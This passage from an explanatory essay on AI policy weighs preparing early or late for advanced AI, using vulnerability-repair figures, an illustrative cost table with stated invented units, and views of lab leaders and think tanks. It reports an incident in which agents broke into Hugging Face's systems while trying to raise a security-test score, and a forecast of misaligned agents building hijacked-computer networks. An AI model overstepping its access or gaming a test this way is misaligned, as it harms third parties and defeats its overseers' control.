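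Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them. A typical fix took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. If 91% of the 6,202 flaws are real, fixing them all would take more than six years, even if maintainers had made all 75 repairs in a single month and kept up that rate.

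Companies with more staff and better tools fixed vulnerabilities much faster. Business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security product to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks, though these may have been less serious on average. At that rate, clearing the open-source backlog would take about two months. A buffer of six to 12 months could therefore be more than enough or far too short, depending on whether volunteer maintainers get help. Funding them might accomplish more than waiting another year.

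Slow progress can also make people less willing to prepare. OpenAI's safety work grew faster after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Altman later said that companies might have to pace AI development so that society has time to harden its defenses. Amodei also took a firmer position in 2026, partly because of the same incident and partly because AI was helping to build its own successors. If AI had improved more gradually, leaders might have had more time to prepare but felt less need to do so.

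Serious harm could also come before advanced AI. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and as the head of an AI company, Amodei has his own reasons for wanting particular rules.

### Preparing too early or too late

People who prepare too early may have to redo the work. Rules written for today's models could be useless for those of 2050, and experts who warn of an imminent danger lose credibility if it doesn't arrive. People who prepare too late may have no laws, trained staff or tested methods in place when they face a dangerous system. Preparing too late is usually worse, but that doesn't make every precaution worth taking now.

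The following example uses invented losses, in arbitrary units that combine money, lost benefits and harm. Preparing now means cheap measures such as training regulators, improving security and requiring companies to report incidents. Restricting AI development now prevents more harm if advanced AI comes early, but it delays medical and economic benefits, a large loss if the danger was decades away. The last three columns show the average loss for different probabilities that advanced AI arrives before 2040.

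| Choice | Cost if AI arrives before 2040 | Cost if it arrives later | Average cost at a 5% chance of early arrival | At 20% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until 2040 to prepare | 100 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 91 |
| Prepare now | 60 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 55 |
| Restrict development now | 30 | 60 | 59 | 54 | 33 |

With these costs, waiting is the best choice only if the chance of early arrival is below 11%. Preparing now is best between 11% and about 63%, and restricting development is best above that. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert has a long timeline, but their answers still imply roughly a 20% chance of a milestone close to advanced AI by 2039. Someone who accepts that timeline should therefore prepare now, and someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts should support restrictions as well.

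This result depends on early preparation being effective. If preparation reduced the harm from early arrival from 100 to only 95, instead of to 60, waiting would be better whenever the chance of early arrival was below 50%. The most serious argument for waiting is that people in 2026 may be unable to do much useful work on systems that nobody has built.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, recommend the middle course. They want the American government to take steps now that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. They stress that slowing AI could also delay new medicines and other large benefits. In an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies make a similar request. They ask the government to support an international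 effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, which they say don't exist yet. They don't ask it to use those tools now. A treaty's inspection methods could take years to design, so starting after an emergency may be too late.

Lifland and his colleagues would go further by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown, mainly because America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown they consider necessary. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The table can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't include what rival countries do.

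Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when events take longer. An organization that expects a crisis in 2027 should therefore keep some money and credibility for 2028 and later, and one that expects to have decades should have something ready in case the crisis comes early.

Work that AI can speed up is often worth postponing, except for what is needed in case advanced AI arrives early. In 2009, for example, a program to formally verify the world's software by hand would have been a poor use of money, because AI was going to make the same work far cheaper. But training inspectors, negotiating treaties and running multi-year trials will take about as long in 2035 as they do now, so postponing them has much less benefit.
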